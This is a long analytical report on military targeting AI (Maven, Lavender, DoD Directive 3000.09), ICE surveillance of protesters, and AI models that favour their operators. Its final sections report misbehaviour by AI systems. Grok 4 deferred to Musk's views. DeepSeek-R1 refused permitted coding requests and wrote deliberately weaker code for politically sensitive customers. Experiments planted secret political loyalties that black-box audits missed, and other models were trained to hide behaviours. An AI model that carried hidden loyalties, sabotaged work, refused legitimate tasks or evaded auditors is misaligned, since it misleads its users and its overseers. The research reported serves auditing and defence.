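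Maven's part in the strike is disputed too. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, and the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October. The former officials who spoke to Albergotti for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blamed the people who compile target lists years in advance. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school and image-comparison software could have detected the new walls.

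Some military personnel had expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. Each side could therefore assume the other was checking the records. The company later added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would rule it out. These could make human review more useful by giving reviewers specific evidence against a recommendation.

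The Pentagon's oversight of such tools is uneven. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines for responsible AI. The office that teaches those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

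### What US policy requires

The main US policy is U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), whose first version dates from 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. The directive distinguishes two kinds of weapon by who selects the target:

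| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Extra approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The weapon, once someone activates it | Usually required before development and again before use |
| Semi-autonomous | A human operator | Generally not required |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise possible targets for its operator. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it may not apply at all to software that produces a target list in an office and has no connection to a weapon.

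On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline fell in early September, and a new version could change the definitions in the 2023 text. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and "targeting recommendations" from causing attacks on US troops. His question implies that a bad recommendation is dangerous even if a person makes the final decision.

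In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The new text describes humans initiating actions in current practice and future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon also acknowledges in the text that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Monitoring is a weaker safeguard than approval because an attack can proceed if the person watching does nothing.

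### The UN talks of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

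Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* notes. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly.

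Even that ban might not cover Lavender. The weapons under discussion select and attack targets without human intervention (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026), but the officers said a person approved every name on Lavender's list, however briefly.

### Whether a rule on human judgement constrains a recommendation

The US directive's standard of "appropriate" judgement sets no minimum review time and does not specify what evidence a reviewer must see. An army could describe a 20-second check as human judgement, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise without its records. The laws of war are stricter, because they require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A commander who approves a list without looking at the evidence may break this rule, whether or not software produced the list. But investigators usually apply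 the rule after people have died, and they need to know what the commander saw.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software that links intelligence to attacks as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring tools like Maven more clearly within the directive. One difficulty is deciding what else would count, since maps and ordinary databases also help armies choose targets. The outdated Minab entry was in a database, so a rule limited to AI could have missed it.

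A more practical rule would require armies to measure whether review works. If a list of 37,000 names contains 3,700 mistakes and reviewers reject only 370 names, at least 3,330 mistakes remain. An inspector could also add test files on known civilians, block any attack on them, and count how many files the reviewers approve. If they approved 95 of 100, they would be catching only 5% of such errors. Armies would object that this takes time in a war, but they could run the test in training or on a small sample.

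Careful review of each name cannot correct the definition of a target. If the definition includes police officers, a reviewer who spends half an hour confirming that a man is a police officer will still approve him. Someone outside the targeting unit, such as a court or a legislature's intelligence committee, would have to examine the definition and the cut-off score, and learn of any change to either before it takes effect.

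## US immigration enforcement and the tracking of critics, 2025–2026

In March 2025 US immigration officials began reviewing more than 5,000 people named on Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles critics of Israel, to find foreign students and academics to deport. After a trial, a federal judge found that two cabinet secretaries had set out to deter pro-Palestinian speech. In the winter of 2025–26, immigration agents photographed people who came to watch their raids and entered some of these observers in a database that shares records with border officers. The evidence about the observers is less settled than the trial findings because it comes from court filings, released documents and the observers' own accounts.

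Most of the agencies involved belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people, its branch Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) investigates crimes, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) checks travellers at the border.

### How officials chose whom to deport

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association challenged the deportations in *AAUP v. Rubio*. Judge William Young heard 15 witnesses over nine days. *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025) reconstructs the steps that led officials from a website to an arrest.

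Early in March, HSI's leaders told Peter Hatch, the head of its intelligence office, to look into student protesters. He could not recall which senior person told him to review everyone on Canary Mission, a site he had never heard of. Nobody had asked him to examine protests before in that job, which he had held since 2019. Other names came from Betar US, a pro-Israel group, and from HSI's leaders. Young made no finding on whether Canary Mission's claims about people were true.

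Hatch's office formed a "tiger team" with analysts from units that normally dealt with terrorism, foreign spies, cybercrime and trade. He testified that an ordinary unit could not have handled the work, and that he could not have told his superiors it would take six months. The analysts searched public and non-public sources and wrote reports on fewer than 250 people, less than 5% of the list. They would normally have written a report on everybody they reviewed, but because the list was so long, they wrote only about people who had taken part in protests, so protesting became a condition for further action.

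*ICE Is Following the Lead of Anti-Palestinian Doxxing Groups* (Lehmann, 2025) is an opinion piece that relays press coverage of the trial. Lehmann writes that 100 students were targeted and that information on more than 75 of them came from Canary Mission. Hatch testified that his team checked the site's claims independently.

ICE's National Security Division then decided whom to refer to the State Department, where a senior official could revoke a student's visa. To deport a permanent resident on foreign-policy grounds, the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had to decide personally. Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped lead protests at Columbia University, went through the whole process in three days:

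| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | HSI analysts | Wrote a report that noted no criminal history |
| 7 March | Andre Watson, ICE's National Security Division | Signed a referral letter that someone else had written |
| 8 March | John Armstrong, State Department | Recommended deportation, relying only on the letter and the report |
| 8 March | Marco Rubio | Declared Khalil deportable |
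| 8 March, evening | Four HSI officers | Arrested him in the lobby of his building |

Every official who handled the case later relied on the analysts' work, much as the reviewers of the Minab strike relied on one outdated record. The referral letter cited a protest at which people handed out flyers written by Hamas, but nobody at HSI had evidence that Khalil had distributed any. Hatch testified that analysts look for "indicators" of support for terrorism and leave others to judge what they mean. Armstrong had to make such a judgement without guidance on what counts as antisemitism, although his department publishes a definition. He warned Rubio that DHS had found no other ground for deporting Khalil and that courts might scrutinise the decision. The government could identify only four earlier uses of the power, all in the 1990s, and none concerned speech inside the United States.

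Rubio said publicly that the policy was not about free speech. He argued that nobody has a right to a visa, and that the government would have refused one to any applicant who announced that they supported Hamas and planned to shut down a university. Young held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free-speech rights as citizens. He found by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require, that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had acted together to deter noncitizens from speaking and assembling. A professor at Brown University testified that after Khalil's arrest she cancelled trips abroad, dropped an article about Hamas and Israel and stopped going to protests.

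It is harder to say whether this was drift. Congress had barred deporting people for beliefs and statements that are lawful in the United States, but it let the secretary of state make exceptions for a "compelling" foreign-policy interest. Rubio relied on that loosely worded exception, and his staff were carrying out presidential orders, although Congress had never voted to make campus protest a reason for deportation.

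### "Catch and Revoke" and the role of AI

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search the social-media accounts of tens of thousands of student-visa holders for apparent support for Hamas, in a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Rubio had sent a cable with that title to more than 200 diplomatic posts on 28 February. According to Young, it told consular officers to monitor visa holders through the government's law-enforcement systems, even after they entered the country, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. An update in May reported that revocations were at least double those in the same weeks of 2024.

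Amnesty International warned in August 2025 that two commercial tools could help the government target pro-Palestinian students. Babel X, made by Babel Street, gathers social-media posts and other online material linked to a name, email address or phone number. ImmigrationOS, from the data company Palantir, is meant to help ICE choose people to deport and track who has left. ICE ordered it in April 2025, after Khalil's arrest.

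Amnesty warned about what the tools make possible. In the process that Young described, Canary Mission made most of the initial selections, and people then read the material, wrote the reports and made the decisions. Databases must have sped up the analysts' searches, but if HSI had owned software that could reliably sort 5,000 profiles, it would have had less reason to take analysts away from counterterrorism. The State Department may still have used AI to screen other visa holders, though the best-documented arrests can be explained without it.

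Staff time limited what the officials could do. A language model would largely remove that limit, but someone would still have to define what counts as support for terrorism, which HSI's leaders had not done for Hatch's analysts.

### The rulings on deportation

Young ruled in September 2025 that the policy violated the First Amendment, and he ordered a remedy in January 2026. If the government worsened the immigration status of someone who had belonged to either association during the case, courts were to presume retaliation unless the government proved otherwise. The remedy does little for foreign students who belonged to neither association.

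The student newspaper The Stanford Daily and an unnamed foreign student brought a related case challenging the deportation power that Rubio had used against Khalil and the separate power to revoke visas. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Memorandum of Decision* (2026), issued on 28 August, that both powers are unconstitutional when the government uses them to punish protected speech. The government can still use them on other grounds.

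The government told the California court that it did not dispute Young's findings of fact. Young found that officials repeatedly acknowledged that none of the reports on the students relied on violence or material support for a terrorist group. An appeals court could still interpret the law differently, but the account of how officials chose the students is unlikely to change much.

### Threats to observers in Maine

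ICE sent 24 teams to Maine in January 2026 for raids called Operation Catch of the Day. Colleen Fagan and Elinor Hilton, who went to watch arrests, allege that agents recorded their faces and cars. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for them by the legal group Protect Democracy, quotes an agent telling Fagan that "we have a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. Hilton alleges that an agent warned her that she would go on a domestic terrorist watchlist if she kept coming, and that agents would visit her house that night.

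The two women sued in February. According to Law&Crime's *DHS agents threatened to put women observing them on 'domestic terrorist' watchlist*, the government accepted that agents had suggested they would record the women's information, but called those remarks contrary to DHS policy. It also said that the encounters had not led the agents to enter either woman in a database or watchlist, and that DHS had since reminded agents in Maine of its rules on free speech. When asked in court, a government lawyer said the agents had acted on their own. The judge refused to issue an emergency order because he could not tell from the evidence whether the threats reflected a policy or the conduct of a few agents.

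Carlyn Williams and Polyxenia Pantos, a married couple, joined the case in April. On 20 January Pantos, driving Williams's car, pulled over for about five minutes to watch ICE agents. That afternoon a man who said he was from DHS called Williams. In NPR's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026), she recalled him saying that people who did this were being added to a domestic terrorist watchlist. DHS declined to comment on the call.

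On 16 March, border officers stopped the couple as they returned from Canada in Pantos's car. Mother Jones' *DHS is getting sued for the truth about its "domestic terrorism watchlist"* (2026) reports their claim that an officer took their phones and passports and asked about Williams's car, which neither had mentioned. These questions were then the couple's main evidence that DHS had kept a record.

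According to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, the government has since acknowledged, in a filing of 18 September, that an HSI agent identified as J.C. entered Williams's name and vehicle in a database, and that this led to the border stop. J.C. had created records on eight people. The government says he believed they might threaten officers and wanted any colleague who met them again to see the information.

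Protect Democracy argues in its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on 2 October, that agents like J.C. were following an accepted practice. The motion quotes messages and testimony that the government had to hand over. Some agents drove ahead of observers to the observers' homes, showing them that ICE knew where they lived. When one team reported what it was doing with some observers, the operation's command centre answered, "Take em home." A witness whom DHS chose to testify on its behalf said that agents who do this are acting within their authority, and that threatening someone with a domestic terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique.

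This testimony is hard to reconcile with the government's earlier assurance that the agents had acted on their own. According to the motion, J.C. had also meant to create a record on Hilton but failed. The government could therefore truthfully say that she was not in any database, even though the threat to put her in one was real.

The motion presents evidence selected by one side, and its public version leaves out many details. According to the motion, a supervisor told agents at the opening briefing to let people exercise their First Amendment rights, but also warned them to expect people who would impede their work. The plaintiffs obtained evidence about agents on only two of the 24 teams, too little to show how often agents on the other teams made threats or kept records.

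Engadget's *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors* reports that the government has asked the court to dismiss the case, which a DHS spokesperson called "meritless". Much of the government's argument is secret. On 23 October the Portland Press Herald asked the judge to unseal the filings, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026). The newspaper argues that even the government's reasons for secrecy are largely hidden.

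### From an agent's entry to a border stop

J.C. used Investigative Case Management (ICM), a Palantir system in which HSI agents keep their case files. ICM can spread a suspicion without AI. Biometric Update cites a 2016 DHS privacy assessment describing a connection that continually copies ICE's records on people and vehicles from ICM into TECS, the system CBP uses to screen travellers. In TECS, those records can serve as "lookout records".

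A copied record does not always lead to a stop. A user can also create a formal alert that instructs a border officer to send the traveller for closer inspection, and the public documents do not show whether J.C. or anyone else did this for Williams. They do show that an agent's decision in January had reached a border checkpoint by March. The officers there had not seen what happened in Portland and had little way of knowing whether the person in the record had threatened an agent or only spent five minutes by the side of a road.

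If an agent placed an alert that lasted 15 years on someone who crossed the border twice a year, that one decision would lead to 30 inspections. Nobody would have to reconsider whether the person was dangerous.

The plaintiffs say that agents in Maine ran observers' photographs through face recognition, using an app that the court records call Mobile Query. Officials have described Mobile Fortify, CBP's app for identifying people in the street, in similar terms, but nobody has established that it was the app used in Maine. An officer using Mobile Fortify photographs a face, fingerprints or an identity document. According to No Tech for ICE's *ICEs Top 10 Surveillance Technologies* (2026), a campaign document, the app searches hundreds of millions of government records, including passport photographs, and shows the officer a name, a birth date and any deportation order.

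According to a DHS privacy document, CBP keeps every photograph taken with Mobile Fortify for 15 years, even if the person is a US citizen and the search finds no match. CBP stores the photographs in its Automated Targeting System. If agents in Maine did use the app, each photograph created a record separate from the eight that J.C. made in ICM.

ICE is also replacing ICM. In June it gave Palantir an order worth about $45.8 million for a platform that combines case files with software for analysing them. Such software can link a person to a car, an address and other people, and can generate new alerts from those links. An older ICE system was designed to delete an analysis automatically when its source records were deleted, unless an analyst had attached the analysis to an active investigation. Biometric Update found no equivalent rule in the public documents for the new platform. It is also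 unknown whether ICE has moved the eight Maine records there.

### The "Agitator Log" and undercover agents in Minnesota

Officials repeatedly denied keeping a database of protesters. Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, told Congress under oath in February 2026 that none existed. In a letter of 21 April, he wrote that ICE did not maintain "any kind of database of U.S. citizens protesting ICE activities". USA TODAY's *ICE secretly tracked protesters* describes a file that the newspaper obtained by suing ICE under the Freedom of Information Act. The file came from ICE's St. Paul office, was titled "Agitator Log", and had 60 entries from spring 2026 about people near a federal building used by ICE.

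Each entry includes the person's number plate, a photograph of the car and an officer's description of the encounter. Some describe possible offences, such as aggressive driving. Others contain milder complaints, such as that someone had followed an officer. One describes a woman who filmed a car and made hand gestures.

The log's entries date from the spring, so they do not prove that Lyons's February testimony was false, but at least two predate his April letter. In February, two unnamed ICE officials told Reuters that the agency was collecting names, photographs and number plates in an internal system, according to Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS' use of facial recognition against protesters*. DHS still denied in October that it ran a database of "domestic terrorists". The released records do not contradict that narrower statement, because the labels they contain are "agitator"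 and "professional protestor".

One of the drivers in the log appears to be Michael Khalili, who recognised his black Hyundai and the dates of his encounters. An officer wrote that the car had followed him for more than 16 miles. In March, the day after an exchange with ICE, Khalili lost his membership of Global Entry, a government scheme that lets pre-checked travellers enter the US faster. Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, represents him and other observers. Its lawyer said the log confirms their allegation that ICE records people to retaliate against them.

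Nicole Cleland, a trained observer, alleges something similar. She says a Border Patrol agent walked up to her car, called her by name and told her he had facial recognition. Three days later the government revoked her Global Entry membership too. DHS denies having a policy of tracking or retaliating against lawful observers. Biometric Update's *Court records detail Clearview AI's role in ICE protest surveillance* notes that no public document connects the encounter to the revocation. The timing in both cases is suspicious, and the government's admission about Williams makes a connection in Cleland's case more plausible, but the evidence in her case is much weaker.

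On 28 January, HSI also opened Operation Puppet Master, which allowed undercover agents to infiltrate groups it thought might threaten federal officers. Agents secretly recorded meetings in churches, libraries and union halls, and joined activists' encrypted chats. At one church they noted the number plates of people attending a meeting, which HSI used to compile profiles with photographs and biographical details. A second investigation, Project Whipple Shield, examined the finances of unions and activist groups.

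These details come from documents that lawyers for Isaac Sant filed in his defence. He is one of 15 people whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to impede immigration officers. At one meeting, participants described their planned demonstrations as peaceful. An undercover agent offered to build things for more aggressive action, but nobody accepted. The New Republic's *How ICE Keeps an Eye on Protestors*, which relays an investigation by the magazine WIRED, reports that more than 100 agents were sent to infiltrate and monitor activists in Minnesota.

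The documents also give the clearest evidence of face recognition in these investigations. The government handed over at least two reports from searches with Clearview AI, which compares a face with photographs copied from social media and other websites. According to Sant's lawyers, one search returned pictures of a different man as possible matches, along with Facebook images of his wife and child. Clearview claims to hold more than 70 billion photographs. If its software wrongly matched two strangers only once in a billion comparisons, a search of the whole collection would still return about 70 wrong pictures:

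70,000,000,000 × (1 / 1,000,000,000) = 70

An investigator therefore has to treat the results as leads to check. The documents do not show that anyone acted against the wrong man, but his family's photographs ended up in an unrelated criminal case.

It is less clear how often agents used face recognition on critics. The Star Tribune's *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are* cites three unnamed current and former DHS officials, who said that ICE was using Clearview and Mobile Fortify in Minneapolis and was also using its surveillance tools to track citizens who had protested. Court documents support the claim about Clearview, but only for the two searches that the government disclosed.

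### Observation, obstruction and the missing check

DHS says it respects people's right to watch and record its officers, and that it acts only against those who threaten, assault or obstruct them. Lyons wrote in his April letter that ICE collects information on people at protests when it reasonably believes they are involved in breaking federal law, or when it needs to protect officers and buildings. Prosecutors accuse one woman in the Minnesota case of driving her car into an officer's truck, and an agency whose staff face such attacks has good reason to keep a description of the vehicle.

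But Lyons acknowledged that ICE keeps information from encounters that do not lead to an arrest, and treats it as an official government record. An agent who feels threatened can therefore create a lasting file on someone who has not been charged with a crime. In July 2025 ICE expanded one of its public notices about the records it keeps to cover bystanders and people officers film by accident.

The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless the information is pertinent to an authorised law-enforcement activity. Much of the legal dispute therefore depends on whether watching an arrest, or following an ICE car at a safe distance, gives agents a reason to investigate. DHS policy forbids targeting people for protected speech. J.C. still entered Williams in ICM, and there is no public record of a second person having to approve the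 entry.

ICE could require a written reason before ICM shares a record with border officers, and that reason would have to meet the standard the surveillance court set for the NSA's telephone searches. ICE could also require a second person's approval and an expiry date. The reason "Stopped her car for five minutes and took photographs" would not meet the standard. An agent could still invent a threat, but the person stopped at the border could ask a judge to compare the written reason with any video of the encounter.

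A correction would have to reach every system that received the original entry. The Maine plaintiffs want the judge to order the government to archive Williams's records in both ICM and TECS, and to stop using information it collected because of their protected activity. To comply fully, ICE would also have to find any links or alerts that its software had produced from those records.

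## AI models that favour their operator without being told to

In the US immigration cases, officials decided to treat protest as a reason to act, and analysts and agents wrote the files. An agency could hand much of that work to a language model, which might favour the agency's leaders, or somebody else, without being told to. The model could infer from its stated identity whose opinions it should share, absorb a political bias during training, or carry a secretly planted loyalty. Evidence of the first two comes from two released products, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, while the evidence on planted loyalties comes from experiments.

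### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering a controversial question. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch got similar results on several other topics. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes opening his own account and asking the chatbot to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict. On his first attempt, it searched the social network X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza.

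xAI had apparently not ordered this. An operator gives a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before any user writes to it. Grok's system prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk. Five months earlier, by contrast, an xAI employee had added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the line because xAI lets them read Grok's system prompts. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, said the employee had not asked anyone to approve the change, as Fortune (2025) reported.

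xAI explained the searches in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it also had the information that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". Willison had suggested much the same explanation himself.

Training may also have contributed. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* notes that Musk had deliberately shaped Grok to challenge what he considers the tech industry's "woke" orthodoxy, and some outside experts thought the behaviour was part of the model itself. Both explanations could be true, since training can make a model more likely to draw such an inference. Outsiders cannot check because they do not have xAI's training records.

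xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The company also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder (2025). An instruction like this works only while it remains in the prompt, and whoever runs the model can remove it, including a government that likes the bias.

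A police force that told a model it was an analyst for the interior ministry would give it a similar clue about whose views to share. But Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion, and it did not treat people who disagreed with him as dangerous. The case shows that a model can defer to its maker's owner without being told to, but not that it would judge his critics more harshly.

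### Political words and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 in January 2025 and published its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so anyone can run it on their own computers. CrowdStrike, a US security company, did this to test whether politically sensitive words affect the code that R1 writes. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt. The plain version told R1 that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The added details were irrelevant to the tasks. The researchers ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and had another language model grade the security of the code.

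With the plain prompt, R1 wrote insecure code 19% of the time. A Western model in the same study did so 16% of the time, according to the legal and security publication Lawfare. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. R1's code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

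In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur group. R1 included a sign-up form and an administrator's page but left out the checks on who could open them, so anyone could have read the members' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website R1 built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning trace, the text it generates before an answer, and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

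The Tibet result is weaker than it first appears. Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 insecure programs, compared with about 48 for the plain version. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, and CrowdStrike had 120 other versions to compare with the plain one. At the usual 5% threshold, several would appear significant even if none had any effect:

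120 × 0.05 = 6

CrowdStrike calls several of its results statistically significant but does not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong are all subjects the Chinese government treats as sensitive. The grading model could also have introduced errors. It agreed with a human on 91% of the 85 programs CrowdStrike checked, but political words in the code might have influenced its grades too. Removing those words before grading would rule this out.

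CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage code for these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine national unity. The company suggests that training R1 to follow such rules may have led it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something negative, which then affected its code. Researchers have seen similar effects, which they call emergent misalignment, when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in unrelated tasks. Alternatively, R1 might write worse code for any contentious customer. The customers named in CrowdStrike's tests included Islamic State, which most governments oppose, and comparing results for such groups with results for groups sensitive only in China would help distinguish between the two explanations. CrowdStrike says it does not have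 enough information to determine the cause.

A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers showed the same pattern, often more strongly. The result is not an independent replication, because the same researchers tested both models and the smaller one learned from R1. Since R1's weights are public, another team could repeat the experiment with more programs per prompt and decide in advance which words to test.

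### How far political bias extends

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would help with foreign influence campaigns. In all but one of the Chinese models, compliance was 55 to 78 percentage points lower for factually grounded claims critical of China than for comparable harmless claims.

Models from other countries can also treat governments unequally. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, tested ten commercial models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism of governments in five countries that punish such criticism, compared with 14% for five countries that do not. The board leaves open whether any developer intended the difference.

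*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, the EU, Russia and the United States with questionnaires, imagined situations and realistic writing tasks. The models often agreed with authoritarian statements in the questionnaires but endorsed such views in fewer than 8% of the realistic tasks. A model's country of origin did not predict its results. Chinese training may therefore teach models to avoid particular subjects without making them more authoritarian in general. An agency that tested a model only with general questions about democracy could miss a bias that appears when a file mentions Tibet.

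A model can also classify a text correctly and still treat it as suspect. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) estimates that three models refused about a fifth of the items they had labelled as not calling people to action. The figure is provisional because it compares labels given in Chinese with refusals in English. An auditor would still be wise to check both how a model labels a file and what it then does with the file.

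### Experiments with planted loyalties

To plant a secret loyalty in a model, someone must be able to influence its training. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty in three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model. They trained the models to encourage users to commit violence or sabotage if the users already held extreme views and acting on those views would help one particular politician. Otherwise, the models were supposed to behave like normal assistants.

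The training file contained about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the model encouraged the user as intended. In others, it refused because the user did not hold extreme views or because a different politician would benefit. These counterexamples made the loyalty narrow. In new conversations where the user held extreme views and the intended politician would benefit, all three models encouraged the user about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked those views, and in at most 1% of those involving a different politician. A version trained without counterexamples wrongly encouraged the user about 20% of the time.

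Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty from the outside, using only the models' responses. They asked the models directly, forced them to begin an answer with particular words, and had them write both sides of a conversation. They repeated five such techniques with different amounts of knowledge about what to look for:

| What the auditor knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
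| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

The three rows with no detections cover 1,350 responses from the three models. Petri, an AI system that runs its own test conversations, also could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones at those levels. When it had both the politician's name and the activating circumstances, it triggered the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations. Untrained models sometimes gave similar answers to such extreme prompts, so auditors need an untrained model for comparison.

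Auditors could test every plausible politician in every plausible situation, but the number of conversations grows quickly. With 1,000 politicians and officials, 50 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, they would need:

1,000 × 50 × 20 = 1,000,000 conversations

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyalty conversations with ordinary ones and had another model rate a random sample of 100 for signs of trouble. When one in eight conversations in the mix was a loyalty conversation, so were five of the seven with the highest rating. When the share was one in 32, one of the three with the highest rating was a loyalty conversation, which would still be enough to start an investigation. But an agency that buys a finished model may never see its training data, and other researchers have found ways to pass on unwanted traits through data that looks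 harmless.

The loyalty was also less reliable in Petri's conversations than in ones resembling the training file, and the models were small. Examining the models' internal workings might have revealed the loyalty, but Lamerton and Roger did not do this.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared tools that examine a model's internal workings with tools that use only its responses. They built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

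The investigator included the right answer 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. It had another model write the beginnings of many texts for the model under investigation to continue, and the continuations often revealed what that model had learned in training. Tools that examined internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received further training that penalised confessions. For those models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These figures are averages across all 14 behaviours, so they do not show how hard the Russian loyalty was to find.

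Human auditors did better in a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to exploit flaws in the way it was rewarded. They gave four teams different kinds of access to the model without telling them about this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found it. Lamerton and Roger add that breaking down the model's internal activity into recognisable features could reveal the objective, whereas questioning the model directly did not. The objective was not political, and success with one model does not show how often such teams would find a loyalty to a politician.

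### Whether models refuse to help with repression

A model without any loyalty can still help with repression if it does what its user asks. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. The scenarios included building mass surveillance, spreading disinformation and finding a company's critics in its user data. Other language models graded each model's answers.

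| Model | Response to direct requests |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Resisted all |
| GPT-5.4 | Resisted all |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Resisted most |
| Grok 4 | Complied with half |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Complied with nearly 80% |

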